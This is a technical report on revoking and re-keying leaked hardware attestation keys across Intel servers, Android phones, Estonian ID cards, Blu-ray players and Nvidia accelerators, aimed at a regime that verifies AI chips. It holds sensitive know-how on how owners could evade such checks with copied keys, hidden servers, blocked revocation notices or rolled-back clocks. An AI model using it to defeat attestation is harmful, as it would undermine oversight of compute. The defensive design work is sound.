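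An inspectorate that relied on this system would have to set its own deadline. If it enforced each recovery from the first day, nearly every honest owner's server would fail. With the 12-month default, an owner could use a copied key for a year after the flaw became public. The board makers' record of releasing fixes suggests a deadline of about four months, although Lenovo still had no fix for half of its products 125 days after disclosure. Until the deadline, the inspectorate could list servers on the old version as unconfirmed.

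After the deadline, an owner who had moved a server abroad and left a copy of $k_4$ behind would have to produce a signature from $k_5$. The owner could install the update on the hidden server and have it respond, but then a timed ping might reveal its location. Otherwise, the owner would need a new way to extract $k_5$. Reinstalling the old microcode wouldn't help, because the processor would then derive keys only for version 4 and below.

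Intel's reference data can also be wrong. From mid-May 2025, the new data for recovery 19 required a BIOS update on some processors when the quicker update through the operating system should have been enough. Scott_R_Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update* calls this "over-enforcing" and attributes it to an oversight. The affected processors included third-generation Xeons, which are common in data centres. Intel scheduled a correction for these Xeons and two other product groups for 8 August, and said the remaining processors would follow. Operators who had done everything right then had to fetch new certificates and refresh their copies of the data.

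Only the most careful verifiers, those who had asked for the newest data, saw the error. In a count, correctly patched servers would have looked the same as servers whose owners had refused to update or were answering with an old key. An inspectorate would need a way for owners to contest a rating and a way to check Intel's data independently.

### Services that accepted unpatched machines

If a verifier stops enforcing update deadlines, stolen keys remain usable. The servers for PowerDVD, a Blu-ray player, accepted out-of-date machines, so a key stolen through a 2018 flaw worked as well as a new one. SGX.Fail predicted that the servers would continue to accept such machines.

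Secret Network, the cryptocurrency network that stores the same master key in every server's enclave, did check that machines had an acceptable status, but in 2022 that status was misleading. Intel and researchers disclosed a flaw called ÆPIC Leak on 9 August that year, eight months after the researchers had reported it. On some platforms, Intel planned to start rating unpatched machines as out of date by 7 March 2023, nearly seven months after the disclosure. In the meantime, anyone could buy an affected computer and download the published attack code, and Intel's attestation would still rate the computer as trusted.

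In October, van Schaik and colleagues bought an affected machine, joined the Secret network by following its ordinary instructions, and extracted the master key, which could decrypt every private transaction since the network began. Secret's developers blocked new registrations on 4 October, three days after the researchers confirmed that the attack worked. A month later they reopened registration for processors without the flaw. Intel brought its recovery forward to 29 November, but recovery for popular servers and desktops did not come until January 2023.

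A recovery controls what a machine can sign in future, but it doesn't take back a secret that the machine has already received. Each machine that joined during those months stored an encrypted copy of the master key on its disk, and the owner of an affected machine could extract the key from that copy offline at any later time. Secret's developers estimated that 4% of the machines registered before the block were potentially vulnerable, not counting anyone who had taken steps to hide.

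Secret could at least stop registrations without waiting for Intel. An inspectorate should keep the same power. Otherwise, until the manufacturer released an update, it would have to accept signatures that anyone could forge.

### Resetting a server's keys

The invented server had one root secret in its fuses, but a real Xeon server's PCK comes from platform keys (also called common root keys) that its processors generate in the field. Operators have to register these keys even if only one processor is installed. The BIOS encrypts the keys so that only Intel's registration service can read them, and puts them in a file called the platform manifest, along with information about each processor. The operator sends this file to Intel. If the service recognises the processors as genuine, it issues a PCK certificate for the whole machine.

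Operators can register a machine in two ways. With direct registration, Intel stores the platform keys, so the operator can later request a certificate by giving only the machine's identifier. With indirect registration, Intel doesn't store the keys, so the operator has to include the manifest in every request. Indirect registration is more work for the operator, but it leaves fewer secrets in Intel's database that could be stolen.

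The BIOS menu also has an option called SGX Factory Reset, which makes the processors discard their platform keys and generate new ones. The operator then has to register the machine again, but doesn't need new microcode or a recovery. The new PCK is derived from the new platform keys, so someone who copied the old PCK can't compute it.

This would help after some thefts. Suppose a company buys a second-hand server whose previous owner copied the PCK. If the company resets the server and keeps it locked up, the previous owner can't imitate the new identity. Elod, who asked on Intel's forum about keys stolen before installation, also asked which recovery steps Intel officially supports after a PCK theft and whether they require a full TCB recovery. Resetting the server and then physically sealing it looks like a reasonable answer, but Intel hasn't confirmed it. Intel's guide recommends a reset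 for routine purposes, such as replacing a lost manifest or switching to direct registration.

A reset helps much less when the regime suspects the owner, who can extract the new PCK the same way as the old one. Intel's guide describes no step that revokes the old certificate, so an owner might register a server, copy its PCK, reset it and register again, and then hold two certified identities for one machine. Attacks on the count have so far needed one genuine chip for each false identity, unless the thief had a manufacturer's key, but repeating these steps might produce many identities from one server.

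Intel could probably detect this, because each manifest contains information about the processors inside, and the same processors would keep appearing. An inspectorate that saw only the PCK certificates might miss it. It would need Intel to link each new registration to earlier ones and retire the old certificate, or it would have to count processors instead of machines. It couldn't treat a reset alone as evidence of cheating, because honest operators also have to register again after they replace a processor or wipe the memory chip that stores the platform keys.

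### Thefts that recovery can't repair

Recovery works only if the thief doesn't have the root secret $s$, which would give them $k_5$ and every later key. Intel can't replace $s$, because it is stored in the fuses, which are among the few parts of the TCB that nobody can change after manufacture. The Gemini Lake processors affected by the leak of the Global Wrapping Key therefore can't recover this way if someone has also read their fuses. A factory reset might not help either, because the registration service presumably recognises genuine processors by keys that come from their fuses. A thief with those keys could register a server that doesn't exist.

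Recovery also assumes that an update can close the flaw. An update could do this for Foreshadow and SGAxe, which exploited leaks inside the processor, but TEE.fail exploited the memory encryption, which microcode can't change. If Intel raised the SVN anyway, it would lock out people who had copied a key but no longer had the machine, such as the previous owner of a second-hand server. Anyone who still had the machine could reattach the interposer and extract the new key the next time the processor signed with it.

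Even so, regular re-keying would make an owner repeat the theft on every hidden server, and each attempt would give an inspector a chance to catch them. Intel's recoveries don't quite provide regular re-keying, because a processor gets a new key only when a fix affects it. Third-generation Xeons, the family that WireTap attacked, needed an update for recovery 19 but not for 20 or 21. A PCK copied from one of these servers in the summer of 2025, after that update, would have kept its rating through both later recoveries.

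Recovery 21, the first after TEE.fail became public, updated only the TDX module, the software that manages protected virtual machines. Servers don't have to register again after this kind of update, so the PCK apparently stays the same. The quote includes the module's version number, but a thief who already had the PCK could write the new number into a forged quote without stealing anything else.

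Recoveries also end when Intel stops supporting a processor. After a first cut-off date, Intel no longer provides security updates to the general market, though it may offer them for a fee. After a second date, it stops looking for flaws in the processor, and from the next recovery on, it no longer gives the processor a positive rating in its reference data. The processor still works, so a count would have to include it, but its owner could no longer get a good rating by installing updates.

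## What happened when leaked keys had to be revoked in the field?

TCB recovery lowers the rating of every processor with a particular flaw, but the certificates for the old keys stay valid. If the manufacturer knows which key a thief has, it can ban that key with a revocation list. Companies and governments have had to do this, or something like it, for servers, phones, identity cards and video players.

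### How a revocation list works

Every certificate has a serial number. To revoke a certificate, the issuer adds its serial number to a published list. A verifier checks each certificate in the chain against the list and rejects the attestation only if at least one of them is on it.

Intel's PCK certificates last seven years, and a revoked certificate has to stay on the revocation list until it would have expired. The list itself expires after 30 days, which forces verifiers to download a newer one. Google once used standard revocation lists for Android phones but found them too inflexible. It replaced them with a single online file that distinguishes permanently revoked keys from suspended ones (Barnes and Willden, *Trust but verify attestation with revocation*, 2019).

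Revoking a key changes nothing on the thief's machine, which can go on producing correct signatures. The revocation binds only those verifiers who fetch the current list and enforce it. For them, a stolen key keeps working for at most

$$u + d + a$$

where $u$ is the time until the issuer learns of the theft, $d$ is the time it then takes to list the key, and $a$ is the greatest age at which the verifier still accepts its copy of the list. With Intel's lists, $a$ is normally 30 days. For a verifier who never checks the list, there is no limit at all.

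A verifier can shorten $a$ by downloading the list more often, but it then needs a rule for when the download fails. Rejecting everyone is safe but disruptive. Trusting an old copy avoids the disruption but gives a thief more time. Some of Android's own code can skip the check for certificates it found to be unrevoked within the past 30 days, so that attestation still works without an internet connection (Chan, *Store certificate revocation status locally*).

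### The key behind the TEE.fail demonstration

Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel key by recording a server's memory traffic, then set up a bot that used a genuine key to produce fake attestations. In response, Intel updated its revocation lists and told verifiers to make sure their copy dated from after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November 2025, 12 days after TEE.fail became public. A verifier who had downloaded the list just before then could have kept accepting the bot's attestations until about 9 December.

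The bot came with a sample verification tool that included a saved copy of the old list. Intel warned that this copy had not been updated, so the tool would still accept the fake quotes. Anyone who used the tool to check whether the revocation had worked would have concluded that it hadn't.

There is no report of harm to honest users, and the key presumably came from the researchers' own machine. Elod had asked on Intel's forum how soon verifiers would reject attestations made with a stolen PCK. The partial answer from this case is less than two weeks, plus the age of the verifier's list. But Intel had an unusually easy job, because the people who took the key announced it and handed out samples. Intel asks anyone who suspects a key is being misused to report it. If a thief uses a key quietly, $u$ could be years.

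### Android phones that shared a key

Since Android 8.0, Google has required phone makers to install a batch key for attestation. Google's *High Assurance Digital Credentials on Android* (2026) says at least 100,000 devices had to share each key to protect their owners' privacy. Google sent the secret keys to the manufacturers, who loaded them into phones on the production line.

Some manufacturers let phones' attestation keys leak, so nobody had to attack a chip to get them. Manufacturers usually stored a phone's key in an encrypted file, called a keybox, that only that phone's secure hardware could open. But A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* explains that some used unencrypted files intended for testing, which anyone who got into the phone's storage could copy. Guardsquare's *Bypassing the Key Attestation API with Remote Devices* (2026) describes another kind of leak, in which a manufacturer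 publishes the keys that decrypt a keybox in one of its own firmware packages.

There is a market in working keyboxes because leaked keys can help people who have modified their phones get banking apps to accept them. Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* says that Google looks for leaked keys on public websites and in the attestations it sees, and typically revokes them within several days of finding them. A-SIT Plus cites community reports that traded keys last from days to a couple of weeks. Many sellers are effectively running a scam, since the key they sell is already on the revocation list or soon will be.

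These figures mostly measure $d$. The time before Google notices a leaked key is harder to establish, especially if its users are discreet. *The Device Passes Attestation. The Attacker Says Thanks* (Licel, 2026) claims that Licel spots misused keys two months earlier on average. Licel is advertising its own detection service, so that number needs independent confirmation.

Revoking a batch key also disables attestation on the uncompromised phones that share it, possibly 100,000 or more. Google says it considers how many devices a revocation would affect, and may delay revoking a key if those phones can get new keys first. This protects owners, but it may let the leaked keys shared by the most phones keep working longest.

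Losing attestation can seriously inconvenience phone owners. PiunikaWeb (2026) collected complaints from owners of unmodified Pixel phones, from the Pixel 4 to the 5a, who could no longer make contactless payments, even after resetting their phones. According to a support message, 17,000 users were affected and there was no fix. A contributor to Google's forum claimed that Google had revoked its trust in the Pixel 4 range because of severe security problems. Both claims are unconfirmed. Another possible cause is a new Google rule that reserves the strongest integrity rating for phones with a recent security update, since these phones no longer receive updates. One owner shared what looked like an offer from Google of €95 off a new Pixel.

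### Certificates that expire within weeks

Bires (2022), in *Upgrading Android Attestation*, gave this harm to owners as one reason for replacing batch keys with remote key provisioning. In the factory, each phone generates its own key pair, and the manufacturer sends only the public key to Google. Once in use, the phone generates new attestation keys and signs a request for certificates with its factory private key. Google's server checks the request against the factory records and sends back short-lived certificates. Google's *Remote Provisioning HAL* describes the aim as a system in which no private key has to be managed outside the phone's secure components.

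The certificates were originally valid for up to two months, and Google now has phones rotate their keys every 14 days. To exclude a phone, Google stops renewing its certificates. This removes much of the weakness of a revocation list, because a verifier that has never downloaded one will still reject an expired certificate. Google can also refuse new certificates to phones with compromised software until their owners update it. If it needs to revoke a key, it can do so for a single phone.

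The phone's own key pair never changes. A thief who extracted the private key could keep requesting certificates until Google noticed. Google could then stop issuing certificates to the phone, but it couldn't safely give the phone a new key pair over the air.

The change has also taken years. Bires expected the scheme to become mandatory in Android 13. According to Google's current rules, it was still optional in Android 15, and only phones that launch with Android 16 have to rely on it entirely. Phones with factory-installed keys can't switch.

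In February 2026, Google began issuing certificates under a new root. Phones that use remote provisioning were due to use only this root from 10 April, while phones with factory keys stay on the old one. A strict verifier could now reject every certificate under the old root without looking up individual keys, but this would also shut out every honest owner of an older phone.

### Estonia's identity cards

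Estonia had to replace the keys on its identity cards, though nobody was known to have stolen them. Each card contains a chip whose keys let its holder use public services and banks online. From October 2014 the cards used chips from Infineon, whose library EUCLEAK later attacked. These chips generated keys that followed a pattern, so someone could compute a card's private key from its public key without touching the card.

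Estonia learned of the flaw in late August 2017. *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017), by the state's information system authority (RIA), reports that the flaw affected about 800,000 cards in a country of 1.3 million people. The government left the cards active at first. The Czech researchers who found the flaw published their full results in late October. ERR News' *President Kaljulaid* reports that on 2 November the government decided to suspend the affected certificates from midnight the following night. The suspension covered about 760,000 cards.

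The bank LHV warned its customers in *Important information for ID-card users* (2017) that a suspended card would no longer work for internet banking or other online services. The card was still valid as an identity and travel document. Owners could restore the online functions from a home computer or at a police service point by installing a software update that avoided the faulty key generation.

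By the following Thursday, about 180,000 people had updated their cards, roughly 144,500 of them remotely, according to ERR News' *Ratas*. After a month, about 330,000 cards had new certificates. Owners of cards that predated the remote update system had to go to a service point, according to ERR News' *18,000 people unable to update their ID cards remotely*. Prime Minister Jüri Ratas said the state needed to improve its ability to update cards.

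After half of the suspended ID cards had been renewed, about 220,000 cards that people had used electronically that year still needed renewal. RIA's *Half of the suspended ID-cards have been renewed* urged their owners to renew them before they needed to file tax returns online. By the deadline of 31 March 2018, owners had renewed nearly 494,000 cards, 356,000 of them remotely. Estonia News' *Nearly 300,000 ID card certificates not renewed by March 31 deadline* says this was 95% of the cards in electronic use, which implies that only about 26,000 of those were left. Most of the nearly 300,000 unrenewed cards belonged to people who hadn't been using the online functions.

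The government then revoked the remaining certificates. RIA said in *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* that it knew of no case of the flaw being exploited. That made the two-month delay look wise, although a careful attacker might have left no evidence. If the government had suspended the cards in August, hundreds of thousands of people would have lost online access before there was an update to restore it. President Kaljulaid gave the country a B+ for handling the crisis.

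### Blu-ray discs that exclude players

The Advanced Access Content System (AACS), the copy protection on Blu-ray and the rival HD-DVD format, builds revocation into each new disc. The disc carries data called a Media Key Block, from which every player except the revoked ones can compute the key to the film. Players don't check a list of banned devices, so a revoked player can't get around the ban by keeping an old list.

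AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System* (2019), the specification from the licensing authority, uses a method called a subset-difference tree. Suppose there are only eight players, numbered 1 to 8, at the ends of a tree that branches in two at each level. To exclude player 3, the authority encrypts the disc's key once, using a key that all the other players can compute. To exclude players 3 and 6, it encrypts the disc's key twice:

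- for players 1 to 4, except player 3
- for players 5 to 8, except player 6.

Excluding $r$ players never takes more than $2r - 1$ encrypted copies, even if there are millions of players.

A player stores a limited set of device keys, about 200 if there are a million players, and uses them to derive the keys for the groups it belongs to with a one-way function that works down the tree. Its device keys start at the branches beside its own position, so it can compute the key for any group it belongs to, but not for a group that excludes it. Thieves who pool the keys of several players still can't compute the key for a group that excludes all of those players, whereas HDCP's keys were related, so pooling enough of them revealed every other device's key.

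The method can exclude players precisely, but the authority first has to identify them. If a thief publishes a player's device keys, the authority can look them up in its records to identify the player. *AACS*, part of a series by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), points out that the thief can instead keep the device keys and publish only the keys to individual discs. Anyone can then decrypt those discs, and the published keys don't identify the player.

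To trace a leak, the authority has to give different players different ways of opening the same disc. Suppose a thief runs a service that decrypts discs on request. The authority can send it test data that only half of all players could decrypt, see whether it succeeds, and divide the remaining suspects in half again. In principle, this identifies one player among a million in about 20 tests.

Freedom to Tinker's *AACS*, a later post in the Princeton series, describes a second tracing aid, sequence keys. Slides from a 2007 conference of the German hacker association CCC list them alongside video watermarks. Different players decrypt slightly different versions of parts of a film, so a pirated copy contains clues about which group of players it came from. A few copies may be enough to narrow down the group.

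In 2007 a person using the name Arnezami published a processing key, the key for one of the groups in the tree. CITP reported that it apparently opened every disc then in existence. Every player could compute this key, so it could not be used to identify the player it had come from. The Princeton researchers described this as a slow start on tracing, because the discs on sale did not yet make good use of the system's features for tracing leaked keys.

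Revocation also inevitably lagged behind the leaks. The authority can put new data only on discs not yet pressed, so a leaked key will open older discs forever. For those discs, $a$ has no limit. New discs lock out a leaked key, but a pirate can then extract another key from a player that still works. Hackers found several of the early keys by using debugging tools to inspect the memory of player programs on their own computers. If a program's maker replaced its keys in an update, the pirate could install the update and search the program's memory again.

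A pirate with several players can also publish one key, wait for the authority to block it, and then publish another, because each player can compute keys for many groups. In theory, the keys of ten players could supply more than 300 pirate decoders in succession.

### What made revocation bearable

| Case | Devices affected | Time to act | Harm to honest users | New keys by remote means? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
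| Intel, 2025 | apparently one server | 12 days after publication | none known | apparently not needed |
| Android batch keys | at least 100,000 phones for each key | usually several days after discovery | phones with the same key fail attestation | no for most older phones; yes with remote provisioning |
| Estonian cards, 2017 | about 800,000 | about two months after the warning | no online services until renewal | yes, except for 18,000 cards |
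| AACS players | every player with the revoked keys | from the next discs pressed | no new discs until the player gets new keys | yes for player programs; it varies for other players |

The number of affected devices does not explain the results very well. Estonia suspended far more keys than Intel revoked, and even more than Google would disable by revoking one batch key, yet most of the people who needed a working card had one within a few months. Each card could get its own new key, and the state had the update ready before it suspended the old keys. People could still show the card at a border, and mobile IDs, which the flaw didn't affect, let some of them log in.

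Without a way to issue new keys, the issuer has to choose between leaving a leaked key in use and disabling honest people's devices. Google faced that choice with batch keys and redesigned the system so it could act against one phone at a time.

Estonia also had the cooperation of its cardholders, who wanted to reach their banks and file their taxes. They had no reason to copy their own keys, and the state could rely on them to install the update. By contrast, many of the people attacking AACS owned the players they attacked. The AACS authority could exclude a player more precisely than Google could exclude a phone with a batch key, but any replacement key went to the same owners, who could try to extract it again.

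## Can accelerators already in data centres be revoked and re-keyed?

Nvidia can revoke the certificate of a GPU already in a data centre, but its published guidance does not describe a way to issue that GPU a new identity. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that a customer whose GPU fails the revocation check stop using the device or software and obtain a replacement. The owner of an H100 with a stolen identity key would apparently have to replace the GPU, whereas Estonians with faulty identity cards could install an update.

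### What Nvidia can revoke

When a verifier asks Nvidia about the certificates in a GPU's chain, the result can be valid, expired, invalid or revoked, with a reason given for any revocation, according to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*. The verifier can include a fresh random number in its request so an attacker can't replay a reply that Nvidia signed before a certificate was revoked.

Nvidia also signs its lists of correct firmware measurements and can revoke the certificates behind those signatures. The firmware or driver version on the list then fails the check on every GPU that runs it, and owners have to switch to a version that Nvidia hasn't revoked. This lets Nvidia withdraw a faulty release without revoking any GPU's identity.

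A revocation with the reason "CERT_HOLD" is milder, and the result includes a warning. In ordinary certificate practice, the issuer can later lift a hold.

### A new attestation key and a new identity

An H100 derives its Attestation Key partly from firmware measurements, so an update that changes the measured firmware gives the GPU a new Attestation Key. The GPU's Device Identity Key then signs a certificate for the new key. The update does not change the fused secret or the Device Identity Key, which Gu and colleagues describe as immutable.

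If a thief uses a firmware bug to copy only the Attestation Key, the stolen key should become useless once Nvidia revokes that firmware. The key's certificate contains a fingerprint of the firmware it belongs to, and Nvidia's service returns an error if the fingerprint in the report doesn't match. The thief can therefore use the key only to attest to the revoked version, which verifiers reject.

If the thief copies the Device Identity Key instead, the update doesn't help, because that key can also certify a forged attestation key for the newest firmware. AMD and Intel mix version numbers into their keys to limit such damage, but nothing published about the H100 suggests that its identity key has a version.

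An owner might therefore reinstall a flawed firmware version to copy the identity key, as was possible on AMD's first server chips. To prevent this, a chip needs rollback protection, which refuses firmware with a version number lower than the one stored on the chip. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* says that going back from version 1.8.0 or later of the Hopper server firmware to 1.7.1 or earlier is "not supported". That could mean the hardware refuses the old version, or only that Nvidia won't help anyone who installs it.

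Nvidia gives more detail about its car processors, which burn fuses to block old firmware. According to Nvidia, the startup software burns the fuses only if the voltage and temperature are suitable, and otherwise tries again at the next start. If an accelerator worked this way, a hostile owner might be able to prevent the burn indefinitely by keeping the chip too hot.

Nvidia can also burn some fuses in GPUs that customers already have. Nvidia explains that, on certain Hopper GPUs, diagnostic software burns fuses to permanently switch off faulty memory channels, so that the customer doesn't have to return the GPU. Giving a GPU a new identity would also require unused fuses reserved for a second secret and boot code written to use them. Nvidia hasn't said that any of its GPUs has either.

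### Caliptra's spare fuses

Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust, backed by AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. It began in the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre designs, and the CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware group, now maintains the code. Chip designers build Caliptra into larger chips. Under the draft of version 2.1 (CHIPS Alliance, *Caliptra*), they are meant to use the reference code unmodified, so an audit of that code could cover many companies' chips.

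CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes how the manufacturer programs a 512-bit root secret into the chip's fuses at the factory and locks the fuses against further changes. The chip derives a key pair from this secret and produces a certificate request, which the manufacturer's certificate authority signs without needing the private key.

Caliptra also leaves four 64-bit slots empty, for random numbers that someone can burn in after the chip has left the factory. The design calls these numbers field entropy. The chip has a factory identity, which depends only on the root secret $s$, and a local identity, which also depends on the field entropy $e$:

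$$k_{\text{factory}} = \mathrm{KDF}(s), \qquad k_{\text{local}} = \mathrm{KDF}(s, e)$$

Filling a slot changes $e$, which gives the chip a new local identity, but its factory identity stays the same for life. The new local identity would help the buyer of a second-hand accelerator much as a factory reset helps the buyer of an Intel server.

Filling a single slot may not be enough if the thief has the root secret, because the thief would then be missing only the new number, which has $2^{64}$, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, possible values. Assuming each accelerator could test ten million values a second, 100,000 accelerators could try them all in about seven months. Filling all four slots at once would make the search infeasible but leave no slots for responding to another theft.

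Other fuses deal with stolen firmware-signing keys. CHIPS Alliance lists masks for revoking the manufacturer's public keys and a 128-bit field for the firmware's security version. Both can be changed after the chips are deployed, so a manufacturer whose signing key is stolen can make chips reject firmware signed with that key, if the owners install the update.

Caliptra's threat model assumes that an attacker may control all of the chip's replaceable firmware, including Caliptra's own. Caliptra therefore keeps its secrets in a hardware vault that software can't read, whereas AMD's boot code passed values from the hash chain to firmware. The fuses hold an obfuscated root secret, but the key that obfuscates it is built into the chip's logic and shared by a whole class of chips, much like Intel's wrapping key. The threat model excludes attacks that open the chip's package.

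Most accelerators now in data centres are probably too old to contain Caliptra. CHIPS Alliance (2024) dates version 1.0 to March 2024 and version 2.0 to July 2025. The H100 reached customers in 2022, and Nvidia announced the B200 in the same month as Caliptra 1.0. Gu and colleagues found that the H100's chain of trust starts with Nvidia's security processor or, in some systems, a separate Microchip controller.

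A company may support the Caliptra project without using the design in its newer accelerators. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding a hardware change to all leading accelerators would take one to four years. An inspectorate should ask each manufacturer which models contain Caliptra, and whether anyone can fill the entropy slots after sale.

### Four kinds of failure

The remedy depends on what the attacker has and whether the chip can take a fresh secret.

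| Failure | H100 or similar | Chip with empty entropy slots |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware flaw, with no identity key lost | update | update |
| Stolen device key, root secret safe | replacement accelerator | supervised re-enrolment |
| Lost root secret | replacement accelerator | supervised re-enrolment, if the thief can't read the new entropy |
| Flaw in unchangeable boot code | redesigned chip | redesigned chip |

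Firmware flaws are routine. Nvidia's release notes for its B300 systems list several rounds of security fixes, including fixes for three vulnerabilities with public identifiers from 2019 and 2021. After each serious flaw, someone should check whether it exposed the identity key, because an update alone is not enough if it did.

Re-enrolment means giving the chip a new identity and recording the new public key in the register. The Open Compute Project is drafting a procedure for issuing new identity certificates to devices. It notes as a drawback that, under the existing standard, only the new key signs the certificate request. That signature can't show that the key is inside a genuine chip. A signature from the factory identity key could, but the thief may have copied that key too.

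An inspector therefore has to be present for the re-keying. The owner's server could pass the inspector's commands to a different machine, so the inspector should put the accelerator in a trusted test machine, have the accelerator generate and burn the new entropy, and read out the new public key. The inspectorate then has to revoke the old local certificate and stop accepting the factory identity on its own. If the owner can extract the new key too, the inspectorate has to repeat the procedure after every theft until the slots run out.

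If the stolen key was in a separate chip on the board, such as a secure element, a technician could replace only that chip. If it was in the accelerator's own fuses, the whole accelerator must be replaced, but the replacement can be the same model because it has a different key. A boot-code flaw is worse, since every accelerator of that model has it. The manufacturer must correct the design, as Nvidia did with the Tegra X1, and then make new chips.

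### Re-keying 100,000 accelerators

Nvidia's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* lists an update time of 10 minutes and 50 seconds for a tray of eight GPUs. If the CPU tray also needs an update, that takes 68 to 85 minutes. Operators can update many servers remotely, according to Nvidia's *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide*, and the GPU tray then needs a cold restart. If the update includes the external root-of-trust chips, someone has to cut the power completely, either with a remotely controlled power unit or by unplugging every power supply.

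Nvidia's *Known Issues* lists further complications. Operators must download the firmware by hand, can't update a GPU separately from the rest of its tray, and must install an intermediate version first if theirs is too old to update directly. After a full power cut, the server's management controller can take up to 10 minutes to come back online.

The rest of the estimate is illustrative. It assumes:

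- eight accelerators per server, so 12,500 servers
- $2 for each hour that an accelerator is out of use, and $100 for each hour of staff time
- $30,000 for a new accelerator, with 10,000 replacements available each month
- 1,000 servers updated at a time
- 50 two-person teams for physical work, each finishing two servers a day
- 12 months to correct a boot-code flaw and begin making new chips.

| Remedy | Downtime per server | Staff time per server | Total cost | Time for the whole fleet |
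|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU firmware update | 1 hour | 6 minutes | about $0.3 million | 13 hours |
| Supervised re-enrolment | 4 hours | 8 hours | about $11 million | 125 working days |
| Replacement accelerators | 4 hours | 8 hours | about $3 billion | 10 months |
| Redesigned accelerators | 4 hours | 8 hours | about $3 billion | 22 months |

The update is cheap enough to repeat several times a year. Re-enrolment takes as much labour as replacement, because both require people to open every server, but it saves nearly all of the $3 billion. This saving is a strong reason to put spare entropy slots in future accelerators, even if few ever need one.

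Replacement costs less if the inspectorate knows which keys a thief has. In the earlier example of copied keys, replacing the whole suspect batch of 10,000 accelerators would cost $300 million, while replacing only the 2,000 affected would cost $60 million.

The ongoing slowdown from attestation could matter more than the occasional update. Nvidia tells customers who can't retrieve an attestation report to make sure confidential-computing mode is on. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured how much this mode slows a server with eight B200s. Well-configured inference was about 1% to 3% slower and training 10% to 13% slower, mainly because the GPUs have to encrypt the data they exchange.

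If all 100,000 accelerators were training models, a 10% slowdown would lose as much computing as 10,000 accelerators provide, worth about $175 million a year at $2 per accelerator-hour. A regime might avoid most of this loss by turning the mode on only for checks, although switching it on or off requires a GPU reset.

### Clusters without an internet connection

Some operators keep their clusters off the internet for security, so a verifier inside such a cluster can't check with Nvidia whether a certificate is still valid. Intel offers a verifier that customers can run locally, but it still relies on Nvidia for firmware measurements and certificate status.

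Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a product called Trust Outpost, which stores both kinds of data on the customer's premises. Customers need an agreement with Nvidia to use it. A stored reply can't contain a random number the verifier has just chosen, so the verifier must accept older replies and set its own limit on their age.

An inspectorate could keep its verifier outside the cluster, with current data, and send in an inspector with fresh random numbers for each accelerator to sign. The inspector would then carry the answers out. Timed pings wouldn't work, but the inspector wouldn't need them to locate a chip after connecting to it directly. If the answers came through the owner's server, however, that server could sign the numbers with copied keys and pass the check.

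If the cluster's own verifier gets new data only when an inspector visits, it may accept a revoked key until the next visit. With visits every 90 days, that could be up to 90 days after the revocation.

### Marking a chip or stopping it

A GPU with a revoked certificate can still train a model. An inspectorate counting accelerators could mark it as unconfirmed and send someone to look at it. An honest owner might lose customers who want confidential computing but could otherwise keep operating it.

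Stopping every affected accelerator would be much more expensive. If the whole example fleet stood idle until replacements arrived over ten months, each accelerator would wait about five months on average, and the lost computing would cost roughly $730 million. With a boot-code flaw, the average wait would be 17 months and the loss about $2.5 billion.

Shutting down accelerators could also stop the wrong machines. If accelerators are built to shut down when they receive a revocation notice, an owner who has hidden some abroad can block the notice, while honest owners' machines receive it and stop. For most suspected thefts, marking is the better first response, but it does not stop anyone from using a hidden accelerator. Preventing that would require a chip that stops unless it regularly receives permission to continue.

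### Licences that expire

Petrie and Aarne suggest that modified firmware might make existing accelerators require occasional authorisation from a manufacturer or regulator. The authorisation could be a signed licence that names one chip and an expiry date. Auditors would renew it only if they had evidence that the owner was following the rules.

To revoke a licence, the issuer simply doesn't renew it, as with Android's short-lived certificates. If a licence lasts for $L$, the accelerator stops after at most

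$$u + d + L$$

where $u$ and $d$ are again the times the issuer takes to learn of a theft and to act on it. The owner can't prolong this by blocking messages, since the accelerator stops when it receives nothing.

If licences last 30 days and the issuer renews them every 15, it would sign about 6,700 licences a day for 100,000 accelerators, a trivial load for a server. In an isolated cluster that inspectors visit every 90 days, each licence would have to last at least 90 days. An inspector who left future licences behind could no longer withhold them.

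Licences don't detect copied keys. An owner could use a copied key to pass the renewal check at the declared site, then send the new licence to the hidden accelerator, which has the same identifier. But once the inspectorate discovers the theft and stops renewing the licence, the hidden accelerator should stop working too.

An expiring licence works only if the accelerator enforces the expiry date. Petrie and Aarne list accurate timekeeping among their design requirements, because an owner who could turn back the clock could reuse an old licence. A licence might instead allow a fixed number of operating hours, which the chip would count. The chip also needs rollback protection, or the owner could reinstall firmware that doesn't check for a licence. If the boot code is flawed, the owner may be able to skip the licence check.

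### Breakdowns and sabotage

One objection to licences is that accelerators nobody has tampered with will fail the checks. This has already happened with Nvidia's attestation. When Nvidia's diagnostics switched off faulty memory channels in Hopper GPUs, the GPUs' measurements changed. Drivers older than version 550.127.05 didn't recognise the change as legitimate, so the GPUs could fail attestation until their owners updated the drivers. If licences had depended on passing, GPUs that failed would have stopped working because of a repair.

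A regime can reduce this risk by investigating each failed check while continuing to renew the accelerator's licence for a limited time. If one legitimate accelerator in 1,000 failed each month, inspectors would have to resolve 100 cases a month in the example fleet. That seems manageable, but a faulty update could make thousands fail at once, so owners would also need a quick way to contest a result.

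The more serious objection is sabotage, because an enemy could attack the licence issuer to shut down a country's AI systems. With 30-day licences renewed every 15 days, no accelerator would stop during the first 15 days of an attack, but all would stop by day 30. Backup issuers and longer licences would give the defenders more time, though longer licences would also let cheaters keep their accelerators running for longer.

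Theft of the signing key is less dangerous with licences than with remote stop commands. Someone who stole the key for signing stop commands could shut down the whole fleet at once, whereas a stolen licence-signing key could be used to keep accelerators running without permission, which would defeat enforcement but wouldn't stop anyone's work. A stolen firmware-signing key would be dangerous under either system, because malicious firmware could disable the accelerators that installed it.

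The security hardware can itself be used for sabotage. Caliptra lets a chip enter a "Scrap" state from any other state without a password, and the chip then erases the secrets in its fuses. This state is useful when an owner retires an accelerator, because nobody can later extract its keys. But anyone who could trigger it on a working accelerator would permanently destroy the chip's identity, so manufacturers should restrict access to it.

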